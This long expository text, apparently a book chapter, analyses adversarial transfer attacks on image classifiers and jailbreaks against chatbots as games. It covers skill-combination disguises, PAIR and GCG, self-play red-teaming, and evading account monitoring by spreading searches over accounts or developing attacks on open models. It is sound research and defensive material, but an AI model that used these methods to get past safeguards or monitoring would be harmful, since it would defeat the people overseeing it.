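Here x is an image, y its correct label and g(x, y, z) the altered image, in which each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε. The random number z lets the generator use a mixed strategy. The classifier f can be any member of the class. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls towards 0.

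The generator's guarantee follows in three steps:

1. For any generator, some classifier in the class does best on its altered images. Call that classifier's average loss m.
2. The target belongs to the class, so its average loss on the same images is at least m.
3. The generator that solves the game has the highest m, so no other generator can guarantee more against the whole class.

The attacker in the filter game got the same kind of guarantee by mixing the two routes.

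However, a guarantee on the average loss does not guarantee a particular number of mistakes. An average loss of 0.69 could come from a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 50% on every image, or from one that gives it almost 100% on 90% of images and 0.1% on the rest.

### An attack on six small images

For *linear* classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, Bose and colleagues find the best attack exactly. With labels +1 and −1 and weights w, the loss is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Changing one pixel by up to ε can shift the total by ε times the size of that pixel's weight, so the worst possible shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. The classifier that best withstands this has the weights w* that minimise

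E[log(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))],

and if none of these weights is zero, the best attack is

x′ = x − y ε sign(w*).

The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, in whichever direction hurts this classifier.

Suppose each image has two pixels, with brightness measured from mid-grey, and ε is 10. There are three light images, labelled +1, and three dark ones, labelled −1, which are their exact opposites. The two pixels play the same role in this set, so the two weights in w* are equal. Call each of them w. The attack lowers a light image's total by 20w, which leaves 10w for the first two images and −10w for the third. The average loss is therefore

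(2/3) log(1 + e^(−10w)) + (1/3) log(1 + e^(10w)).

This is lowest when e^(10w) = 2, so w is about 0.069. Both weights are positive, and the attack subtracts 10 from every pixel of a light image and adds 10 to every pixel of a dark one.

| Light image | After the attack | Dark image | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | (10, 0) | (−20, −10) | (−10, 0) |
| (10, 20) | (0, 10) | (−10, −20) | (0, −10) |
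| (5, 5) | (−5, −5) | (−5, −5) | (5, 5) |

A linear classifier could label all six original images correctly, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. After the attack, the dark image at (5, 5) lies halfway between two light ones, so no straight line separates them. The same is true of the other three images. Every linear classifier therefore fails on at least two of the six, and its average loss is at least 0.637, only slightly below the 0.693 it would get by guessing. The attacker can guarantee this minimum loss without knowing the target's weights.

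### Which conditions fail for neural networks

For this game to have a Nash equilibrium, the order of "max" and "min" must not matter. Bose and colleagues prove this under the following conditions:

- The loss is convex, which means that averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. The measure of how much an image has changed must be convex too.
- The class is convex, so any weighted average of two classifiers in it is also in it.
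- The generator can be any function that respects the limit ε.

Neural networks meet only the first condition. Averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size and architecture can compute, so the class is not convex. The generator is also a network with limited capacity, so it cannot represent every function. Bose and colleagues argue that networks come close enough to meeting the conditions for the equilibrium to be a sensible target, but they do not prove it. They also leave open whether training finds the equilibrium.

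Part of the guarantee still holds, because the first two steps above apply to any class. But the attacker no longer knows m. Training produces one fairly resistant classifier, and another in the class may be more resistant. The loss measured in training can therefore overstate the loss that the attack guarantees, just as a weak search for a best response makes a poker program look safer than it is.

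### Narrowing the class to useful classifiers

A classifier could resist the generator by becoming bad at its ordinary job, but nobody would deploy it. Bose and colleagues therefore add the loss on unaltered images to the game, with a weight λ:

max_g min_f (loss on altered images + λ × loss on ordinary images)

The representative classifier now has to do well on both. If v is the value of this game, every target in the class satisfies

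loss on altered images ≥ v − λ × loss on ordinary images.

The guarantee is therefore strongest against targets that perform their ordinary task well, which are the ones an attacker is likely to face. Bose and colleagues report that the most effective attacks required a λ above zero.

### The experiments of 2020

Bose and colleagues tested their generator on two standard sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's colour photographs. They compared it with four transfer attacks that use a source model to calculate changes to an image. One keeps momentum from step to step, and the others also resize the image, shift it, or rely more on certain connections in the network.

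In the first test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but had different training images. On MNIST, the generator and the best older attack both fooled the targets on 89.5% of images. On CIFAR-10, the generator fooled them on 87.0% of images and the best older attack on 84.0%.

In the second test, the attacker had the target's training data but not its architecture. For each source, the table gives the range of error rates across five kinds of CIFAR-10 target. Without an attack, these targets misclassify 7–13% of images.

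| Source | Best older attack | Generator | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74–90% | 80–97% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61–77% | 82–97% | 36.2% |
| VGG-16 | 59–65% | 85–98% | 44.0% |

The three gains average 29.9%, or about 21 percentage points. The generator did worse with a fourth source, a Wide ResNet. It produced an error rate of 40.8% on VGG-16 targets, compared with 69.1% for the best older attack, although a second version of the generator reached 86.2%.

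For the third test, the researchers attacked models that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them. The average relative improvement was 54.1% on MNIST and 40.3% on CIFAR-10, which gives the overall figure of 47.2%. Relative improvements look large when the starting point is low. For example, the error rate of the hardest MNIST model rose from 3.1% to 5.9%, a relative improvement of 90%. The average gain was 12 percentage points on each set of images. The hardest CIFAR-10 model misclassified 21.6% of the altered images, but it already misclassified 12.9% of ordinary ones.

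The best attack on a known model can be a poor choice against an unknown one. Some attacks find the smallest change that fools the source. When Bose and colleagues tried one of these on other models, the error rate was 10.4% on CIFAR-10, while attacks that used the full allowance of ε reached over 90%. The smallest change only just crosses the source's boundary between two labels, so it may not cross another model's boundary, which is in a slightly different place.

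### Ranking what attackers know

Although these attackers could not query the target, they knew a good deal about it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, propose a way to rank such knowledge. They sort it into four categories:

- *Model:* an attacker may have the parameters, be able to query the target for scores or only for labels, or know the exact architecture or only a list of possible ones.
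- *Data:* the attacker may have the training set itself, other data from the same source, or unrelated data.
- *Training:* the attacker may have the whole training procedure, or only parts of it, such as the loss function.
- *Defence:* the attacker may know the defence and its settings, the defence without its settings, or only a list of possible defences.

One piece of knowledge ranks above another if the attacker can easily work out the second from the first. For example, parameters rank above scores, and scores rank above labels. Some kinds of knowledge can't be ranked against each other, such as the target's architecture and a few of its answers, because neither reveals the other.

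If a tester's attack succeeds 60% of the time using only public data and a guess at the architecture, any attacker who ranks higher in every category could do at least as well.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum then compared published attacks. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with access to the parameters succeeded on 99.96% of images. Bose and colleagues' generator, which had access to the training data and parts of the training procedure but not the architecture, averaged 92.6%. An attack with only unrelated data reached 47.2%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that knowledge of the data and training can largely make up for not knowing the model, and that many papers on transfer attacks assume this knowledge without stating it.

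Their evidence supports this for undefended models, but not firmly, because they compared results from different papers with different targets. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, four transfer attacks that relied on much the same knowledge had success rates from 19% to 93%, so the method also matters. For defended CIFAR-10 models, they report an average of 47.5% for the generator, but the five figures behind it average 42.5%. That is close to the 42% for two attacks with full access to the parameters. However, those two attacks were tested on about a dozen strongly defended models, while four of the generator's five targets used a weaker defence. On the fifth, the generator reached only 21.6%.

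A website that keeps its classifier secret but trains it on a public set of images may thus be hiding the less important of the two. None of the attacks that Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed used knowledge of the defence, so their comparison does not show how much keeping the defence secret helps.

### When the attacker assumes the wrong class

The guarantee depends on the class of classifiers that the attacker assumes. If the class is too wide, the attacker has to prepare for classifiers that nobody uses. Suppose the class in the six-image example contains every possible classifier instead of only the linear ones. The altered images in the table are all different, so some classifier labels all six correctly, and the attack guarantees nothing. The attacker's best option is now to turn the two faint images, (5, 5) and (−5, −5), into the same mid-grey, so that no classifier can tell them apart.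 The other images are too far apart for this. The new attack guarantees an average loss of only 0.23, compared with 0.637 against linear classifiers. Bose and colleagues prove that, in general, widening the class never raises the loss that a given set of altered images guarantees.

If the class is too narrow, the target may not be in it. An attacker who assumes the target uses only the first pixel will change only that pixel. The light images become (10, 10), (0, 20) and (−5, 5). The second pixels are still 10, 20 and 5, so a target that uses only the second pixel labels all three images correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover this target, and the attacker can't find this out before the first real attempt.

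Defenders face the same problem. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) treats defence as a game between a classifier and a class of attacks. On MNIST, a simple attack raised an undefended classifier's error rate from 2.6% to 98.3%, and retraining on the altered images lowered it to 1.5%. A fresh attack on the retrained classifier then worked again. The classifier became moderately resistant to the other attacks in the series after 80 rounds of attack and retraining. Solving the game directly gave a better defence, but it was designed for attacks that follow the classifier's gradient and was weaker against attacks from a trained network, which were outside that class.

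The attacker can sometimes avoid guessing. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network architectures to resist adversarial examples and compared them with ordinary versions. They then transferred attacks between some of these models. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

| Source | Ordinary target | Resistant target |
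|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Resistant | 26.6% | 13.2% |

If an attacker wrongly assumes that a resistant target is ordinary and uses an ordinary source, the target keeps an accuracy of 48.1%, whereas a resistant source would have reduced it to 13.2%. A resistant source is also better against ordinary targets, so an attacker who knows nothing about how the target was trained does better on average with a resistant source. Similarly, Bose and colleagues had found that their generator worked best when its practice opponent also trained on other adversarial examples. Publishing a resistant model therefore helps attackers by giving them a better source.

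### Transfer to unseen models in 2026

Transfer attacks have improved a great deal since 2020. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested more than a hundred of them under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). For most attacks the source was one ResNet-50, a convolutional network like those in older versions of KataGo. The 13 targets included the source itself, four vision transformers and five defences. The momentum attack that Bose and colleagues used for comparison succeeded on 38% of images on average, and the best attack, OPS, succeeded on 91%, so beating the methods of 2020 is no longer much of an achievement.

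The benchmark also shows that the choice of source models can matter less than the method. Against one vision transformer, the momentum attack succeeded on 14.5% of images. Using four convolutional networks as sources instead of one raised this to 32.2%. OPS reached 90.6% with the single ResNet-50, by applying many random transformations and small perturbations while calculating the changes to each image. In effect, it attacks many variants of one model. This is similar to the idea behind Bose and colleagues' game, but OPS lacks the game's guarantee. A tester who had tried only the momentum attack might have concluded that vision transformers were safe from attackers who have only convolutional networks.

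Defences still help. OPS succeeded on 60.9% of images against a target trained on adversarial examples, and another attack reached 70.8%. Even the weakest attacks succeeded on about 38% of images, which suggests that this target also misclassifies many unaltered images. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did no better than older ones, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Published success rates can therefore be a poor guide for testers choosing an attack.

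All these figures count any wrong label as a success, but a real attacker may need a particular one. Someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass as harmless gains nothing if the classifier mistakes it for a different kind of forbidden picture. When OPS had to make the classifier give a chosen label, its average success rate fell from 91% to 38%. The best attack for this purpose averaged 57%, but it almost always failed against four of the five defences. An estimate that ignores what the attacker wants may therefore be far too high, as in other general-sum games.

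Transfer attacks also work on commercial models that describe images in words. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) alter a picture so that a model describes a different scene chosen by the attacker. They cover parts of the picture and ask an openly available model what it sees, sometimes with a leading question. They concentrate the changes on the parts that affect the answers most, and calculate those changes on several other open models. Without any queries to the target, this succeeded on up to 93% of pictures across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they put the questions to the target itself, the best result was 97%. These are the highest figures rather than averages, but they suggest that blocking practice queries would not have protected these models much.

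Other results are less favourable to the attacker. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer to commercial models is weaker because they differ more from the available sources, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) finds that models from the GPT-5 series resist better than those from the GPT-4.1 series. Such resistance may not last. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), an earlier method made Claude-3.5 describe the attacker's chosen content in 7% of cases and a new method did so in 26%, so an owner who had relied on the earlier method would have underestimated the new attack by almost a factor of four.

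## Chatbot safeguards and open-ended language

An attack on an image classifier may change each pixel only slightly, which limits the attacker's options. A chatbot user can type anything, read the reply and try something else, but usually knows little about the safeguards.

### Four layers of defence

A company that runs a chatbot usually protects it with several safeguards. An *input filter*, often a small language model, checks each message and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The chatbot itself is trained to refuse harmful requests. An *output filter* checks the answer, often together with the question, before the user sees it. The company also uses *account monitoring* to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and may warn a user or close an account.

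The user sees only an answer, a refusal or an error message. A refusal may come from the chatbot or from a filter. A vague answer may mean that the chatbot misinterpreted the question, lacks the answer or is withholding it. In each case, the possibilities belong to the same information set because the user cannot tell them apart. Account monitoring is the hardest layer to observe, because it may react days later or not at all.

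Several layers of safeguards protect better than one only if they fail on different requests. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, 0.1% get past all three, but if all three miss the same 10%, the second and third layers add nothing. Attackers look for requests that get past every layer, so a tester who multiplies the average miss rates will underestimate the harm.

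### More messages than anyone can list

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, often from a vocabulary of about 100,000. That allows 10⁵⁰⁰ messages of 100 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points in no-limit hold'em. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful messages to list. In a longer conversation, a complete plan of attack would also have to include a next message for every possible reply.

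Researchers therefore work with a smaller action space. Some list known ways of disguising a request, an abstraction similar to limiting a poker program to a handful of bet sizes. Others train a language model to write attacks, usually by rewording a fixed collection of requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) keeps its attacker close to readable text because nobody could search every sequence of tokens. With either approach, messages outside the smaller space remain untested.

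### Attacks as combinations of skills

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, use a list. A *skill* is something a language model can do, such as write a poem or use a metaphor, and an attacker can use it to hide what they want. The game has four steps:

1. Chance picks the attacker's intent i, the forbidden thing they want, with probability p(i).
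2. The attacker picks a combination s of k skills and writes a message that disguises the intent.
3. The chatbot answers.
4. A filter reads the message and the answer, and either blocks the exchange or lets it through.

The attacker's payoff is 1 if the exchange gets past the filter and 0 if the filter blocks it. The defender wants to minimise this payoff, so the game is zero-sum. The defender has a limited budget c of effort to divide among all pairs of intent and combination. One unit on a pair makes detection certain, and half a unit makes it 50% likely.

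The best-responding attacker uses the combination with the lowest chance of detection for each intent. If a(i, s) is the chance of detection, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − Σᵢ p(i) × minₛ a(i, s).

Wu and colleagues treat this attacker as the limit of what known methods can achieve. Some attacks use the same trick for every request, and others search for a good trick by trial and error. Neither can evade detection more often than an attacker who uses the least-detected combination of skills for each intent, because an average detection rate is never below the minimum. This limit applies only to attacks built from the skills on the list.

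In equilibrium, if effort against one combination gives no protection against the others, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (c / N) × maxᵢ p(i),

where N is the number of combinations. The attacker always uses the least-guarded disguise, so the defender should guard all disguises of an intent equally. Raising detection for one intent by a given amount costs the same whichever intent it is, so the defender spends the whole budget on the likeliest one. The calculation is much like the one for patrols, with units of effort in place of guards.

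Suppose attackers want one of two forbidden things, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. There are ten skills and the budget is 5.

| Skills per attack | Combinations | Detection of the likelier request | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 2 | 45 | 11% | 0.933 |
| 3 | 120 | 4% | 0.975 |

The attacker gains a great deal by combining skills, because the number of combinations grows much faster than any realistic budget. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference) also concludes that attackers can often create more combinations than defenders can monitor.

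This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that protection against one disguise does not carry over to another. If effort against one disguise instead gives half as much protection against every other disguise of the same request, a budget of 5 is enough to detect every attack in all three rows. Wu and colleagues allow for such transfer in their general formula, but not in their simple equilibrium formula. In a more realistic version of the game, they also assume that answers become less useful as the disguise gets more complicated. The attacker then does best with a limited number of skills.

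### The skills attack in practice

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues used ten skills and 100 forbidden requests. Their program first tried every skill on every request five times, using 5,000 prompts, to find the skills that each chatbot refused least often. It then wrote 20 prompts per request with those skills. An attempt succeeded if it got past the filter and produced an answer that GPT-4.1 rated at least slightly useful for the hidden intent.

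| Target | Best older attack | Skills attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19% | 25% |
| Vicuna | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 52% |

On the somewhat newer GPT-4.1, the skills attack succeeded 48% of the time. The small loss on Vicuna shows that this program only approximates the best-responding attacker. The program also had an advantage that outsiders usually lack, because it ran its first round of probing on chatbots without the extra filter.

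Success rates do not measure how much an answer helped. On GPT-4, the average successful answer scored about 2.5 on the rating model's scale from 1 (no help) to 5 (full help). One of the older attacks succeeded only 20% of the time, but its successes averaged about 3.7. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, older attacks also obtained more help in total. The attack with the highest success rate may therefore not be the one that does the most harm overall.

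These tests show that more options help the attacker. On GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with two skills on its list, 31% with five and 45% with ten. It succeeded 50% of the time when it used two skills per message. The tests do not check the equilibrium formula, because the defender did not redistribute its effort as the list grew.

### Misleading the attacker

Since a larger budget helps little in their game, Wu and colleagues propose deceiving the attacker. The defender could accept a disguised request but return a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker would then mistake the disguise for a weak point and keep using it, so the defender would need to guard only that disguise. If c is a whole number, the attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the combined probability of the c most likely intents, regardless of the number of combinations. In the example, one unit of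 effort for each of the two requests would stop every attack.

Wu and colleagues prove that this defence is optimal, but the proof assumes that the attacker believes the false signals. With ten disguises, an attacker who ignores all signals and picks one at random succeeds at least 70% of the time, however the defender spends the budget. An attacker who recognises the two decoys can do better, succeeding 80% of the time if the defender keeps both fully guarded and spends the other three units as well as possible. In that case, the defender would have been better off without the deception. Attackers can also check for decoys simply by reading the answers to see whether they are useful.

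Wu and colleagues made their attack program use the combinations that each chatbot already defended best, so their experiments do not show whether attackers would be deceived. The program's success rate fell by 40% to 71% across the four targets in the table. It fell from 52% to about 31% on GPT-4, and from 45% to about 13% on GPT-3.5. These results show how much a successful deception could achieve without any extra work on the decoys.

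### What a list of skills leaves out

Reducing language to skills makes the game solvable, but it discards most of what an attacker can vary. The game assigns one detection probability to each pair of intent and combination, although two poems with the same hidden purpose can have very different results. PAIR, the older attack that did best on Vicuna, uses a language model to revise the wording repeatedly. Some attacks use no recognisable skill. GCG, for example, searches by computer for strings of characters that make no sense to a reader.

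Each attack in the game is also a single message. Real attackers can spread a request over a conversation and choose each message based on the last reply. A defender who knows only the detection probability of a single message therefore cannot tell how often an attack over a whole conversation would succeed.

Finally, the defender needs to know how likely and how serious each request is. Wu and colleagues give every success the same value and assume that p(i) already reflects how important each intent is to the attacker. A defender who set p(i) by frequency alone could spend the entire budget on a common nuisance and leave a rare but catastrophic request unguarded.

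The most successful attack from a list gives only a lower bound on how well the worst attack could do, so researchers also use a language model to generate new attacks.

### One model in both roles

*Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) presents a programme in which one language model attacks itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, Self-RedTeam. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request. Half of the requests are harmful, and the attacker tries to disguise them; the other half are harmless, and it tries to make them look harmful. As the defender, the same model sees only the rewritten message and replies. In each role, the model can reason in private before it writes.

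A separate judge model decides whether the message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The table shows the defender's payoff if both parts of the reward are worth one point.

| Request | Reply | For avoiding harm | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
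| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that always replies correctly gets 2. Both roles also earn a reward for using the right format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the meaning of the original request, so the full training reward is not exactly zero-sum.

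Liu and colleagues chose a zero-sum game because it lets them prove a safety guarantee. They assume that a refusal always scores zero and a harmful reply scores less than zero. The argument has three steps:

1. The defender could refuse everything and get zero, so in a Nash equilibrium it gets at least zero.
2. If some message drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send that message every time and push the defender's payoff below zero.
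3. In equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching, so no such message exists.

The guarantee covers even messages that the attacker never sends in training. Like the zero-sum guarantee in the network games, it does not depend on what a real attacker wants. But it holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard. It also defines harm by the judge's verdict and assumes that the attacker could find and send any message. When the defender chooses its words partly at random, as language models usually do, the argument limits only the average score of its answers to each message. If safe answers earn positive scores, they can offset the score of an occasional harmful one.

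### Blanket refusal and nonsense

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that this guarantee does little to ensure that the defender is useful. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no safe answer scores above zero. A defender that refuses everything then scores zero, as does an ideal defender that would have answered every harmless question helpfully. Both are in equilibrium with this attacker, and training on these payoffs does not favour the ideal one.

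Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests to prevent this. In the simple game used in the proof, the attacker may stop sending them, but in training they make up half of the requests supplied, and the attacker loses reward for changing their meaning. However, extra rewards can also change the equilibria that a guarantee relies on. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) identifies a safe kind of extra reward, which adds the same amount to a player's payoff whatever strategy that player uses. A simple bonus for answering does not meet this condition. In one example, every defender strategy was an equilibrium strategy before such a bonus was added, and afterwards only the strategy of always answering was.

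*MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender with separate rewards and uses a stricter definition of equilibrium. The defender must give a best reply to every possible message, including those the attacker would never send. If the defender can always refuse, and refusing scores zero, no best reply can score below zero, whatever the attacker's payoffs are. This gives a similar safety guarantee without a zero-sum game, but training a defender to meet the definition is extremely hard, since nobody can check every message.

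A zero-sum reward can also favour nonsense. Paulus and colleagues want their defender to answer a harmful request with safe information on a related subject. They call this *deflection*. The table shows possible scores for three replies to such a request.

| Reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, rewarded for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
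| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much from confusing the defender as from extracting dangerous information, and confusing it is easier. It would therefore stop looking for the attacks that matter, and the defender would get no practice against them. The attacker in the last column has no incentive to cause confusion, because it gains nothing from gibberish.

Using one model as both attacker and defender causes a different problem. La Malfa and colleagues point out that every update to the attacker also changes the defender, so the attacker may never become much stronger than the model's own defences. They kept the original model fixed and trained a small separate add-on for each role. On 100 harmful requests to the original model, their attackers succeeded 35% of the time against a small version of Qwen2.5 and 24% against a larger one, compared with 18% and 9% for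 Self-RedTeam's attackers. A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have underestimated the success rate by about half or more.

### Two models with different goals

Meta's programme, which Paulus and colleagues call AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender as separate models. For a harmful request, the defender's reward depends on how well it deflects, and the attacker's on how far the defender complies. For a harmless request, the defender is rewarded for being helpful and the attacker for making it deflect. The two rewards do not sum to zero, so the game is general-sum. In most versions, a language model judges replies by picking the better of two, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them. The attacker must preserve the meaning of the original request.

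Each model loses reward for moving away from its starting version, which keeps its text readable. For the defender, the best reply to a message has a simple form:

probability of reply y ∝ (original probability of y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reply's score and β, which is 0.1 in the experiments, sets the strength of the pull. Paulus and colleagues use this to argue that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The defender has one best reply to each message, and the attacker then has one best way of rewriting each request.

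This argument assumes that the probabilities for each message can change independently, which is not true of a neural network. It also assumes that the equilibrium defender's reply can depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the attacker's message. If the same message could come from a harmful or a harmless request, both cases belong to one information set, and the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses the message for each. The defender's problem is then no longer separate from the attacker's, so the argument for a single equilibrium no longer holds.

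Even the exact equilibrium would not guarantee safety. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer half of the time and a safe one otherwise. If the safe answer scores one point higher, the equilibrium defender gives the harmful one only 0.005% of the time. If the safe answer scores 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to a judge who prefers it in 55% of comparisons, the defender gives the harmful one 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues claim that an equilibrium defender is safe, whereas Paulus and colleagues claim only that an equilibrium exists.

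### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Jaques reports that Self-RedTeam cut harmful outputs by up to 95% while increasing refusals by only 5%. The 95% figure matches a test of undisguised harmful requests, in which the Llama 3.1 model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On a harder set of disguised requests, the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. For the four models that already had safety training, Liu and colleagues report average relative improvements of 33% to 45%. Jaques's closing description of the procedure as "95% safer" therefore greatly overstates the typical result.

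The 5% figure also appears to come from the Llama model, which answered 98.4% of one set of harmless requests before training and 93.6% afterwards. On another set, it answered slightly more after training than before. The drop was larger for a version that had started without safety training, which answered 99% of harmless requests before and 81% afterwards.

Paulus and colleagues tested both programmes with the same judge. They used the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had trained, but had to train the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves, using the published code. All figures are percentages.

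| | Qwen: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers under PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Harmful answers under GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
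| Alarming-sounding harmless requests answered | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

AdvGame is clearly safer on Qwen but causes a few more needless refusals. On Llama, both programmes left the model unhelpful on more than a quarter of the disguised harmless requests, far above the increase that Jaques reports. A developer who looked only at harmful answers would have chosen another version of AdvGame, in which the judge scored replies instead of comparing them. On Llama, that version reduced harmful answers to disguised requests to 1.5%, but the model answered fewer than half of the harmless ones.

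AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, its judge and its use of two models, so the comparison cannot show how much it gained by giving up the zero-sum reward. In the GCG row, AdvGame's defender is no better than Self-RedTeam's against unreadable strings, because AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text. Paulus and colleagues excluded unreadable attacks on purpose and recommend catching them with a separate filter.

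Self-RedTeam training also left the models vulnerable to attacks over longer conversations. Liu and colleagues tested them against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded in 76% to 88% of attempts against the original Qwen models and in 62% to 80% after training. Self-RedTeam's game consists of one message and one reply, so the defender had not been trained against multi-turn attacks.

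Attackers trained together with a defender can also help test other models. Given ten tries per request, AdvGame's attacker got a harmful answer from the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen for 41% of requests, although it had not trained against that version. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed model instead, the attacker used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. One tactic may be enough to measure how badly a single model can fail, but it prepares the attacker poorly for a defence it has never seen. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker against varied defenders at once, which makes the attacker less dependent on the weaknesses of any one of them.

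None of these programmes has the stopping test of double oracle, so training can settle down even if a much better attack exists.

### Monitoring across many requests

Results from outside these programmes give defenders good reason for caution. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the published defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to them. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an automated search got past leading classifiers when its only feedback was whether the safeguards had blocked it, though it triggered many flags in the process.

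A safeguard that judges each message separately lets an attacker fail thousands of times without consequence. Account monitoring can add up those failures and stop the attacker. Suppose a search needs 1,000 attempts and the filter flags half of them, while an ordinary user triggers one flag per 1,000 messages. If the company suspends accounts after 20 flags, the search ends after about 40 attempts, while the ordinary user would need about 20,000 messages to reach the same limit. The skills attack would also have stood out, because GPT-3.5 refused 22% of its prompts, or about 440 out of 2,000, even when the attack used its chosen skills.

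Attackers can avoid such a limit by spreading the search over many accounts, so the company also needs to look for similar messages from different users. Delaying account closures helps, because an attacker whose account closes immediately can tell which message triggered the closure. Monitoring is much weaker if the attacker develops the attack on an openly available model, where nobody counts the flags, and uses only the finished version on the real chatbot. Someone who copies a published attack may also trigger no flags. Testers should therefore record how many flags each attack triggers during development and how many it triggers when reused.
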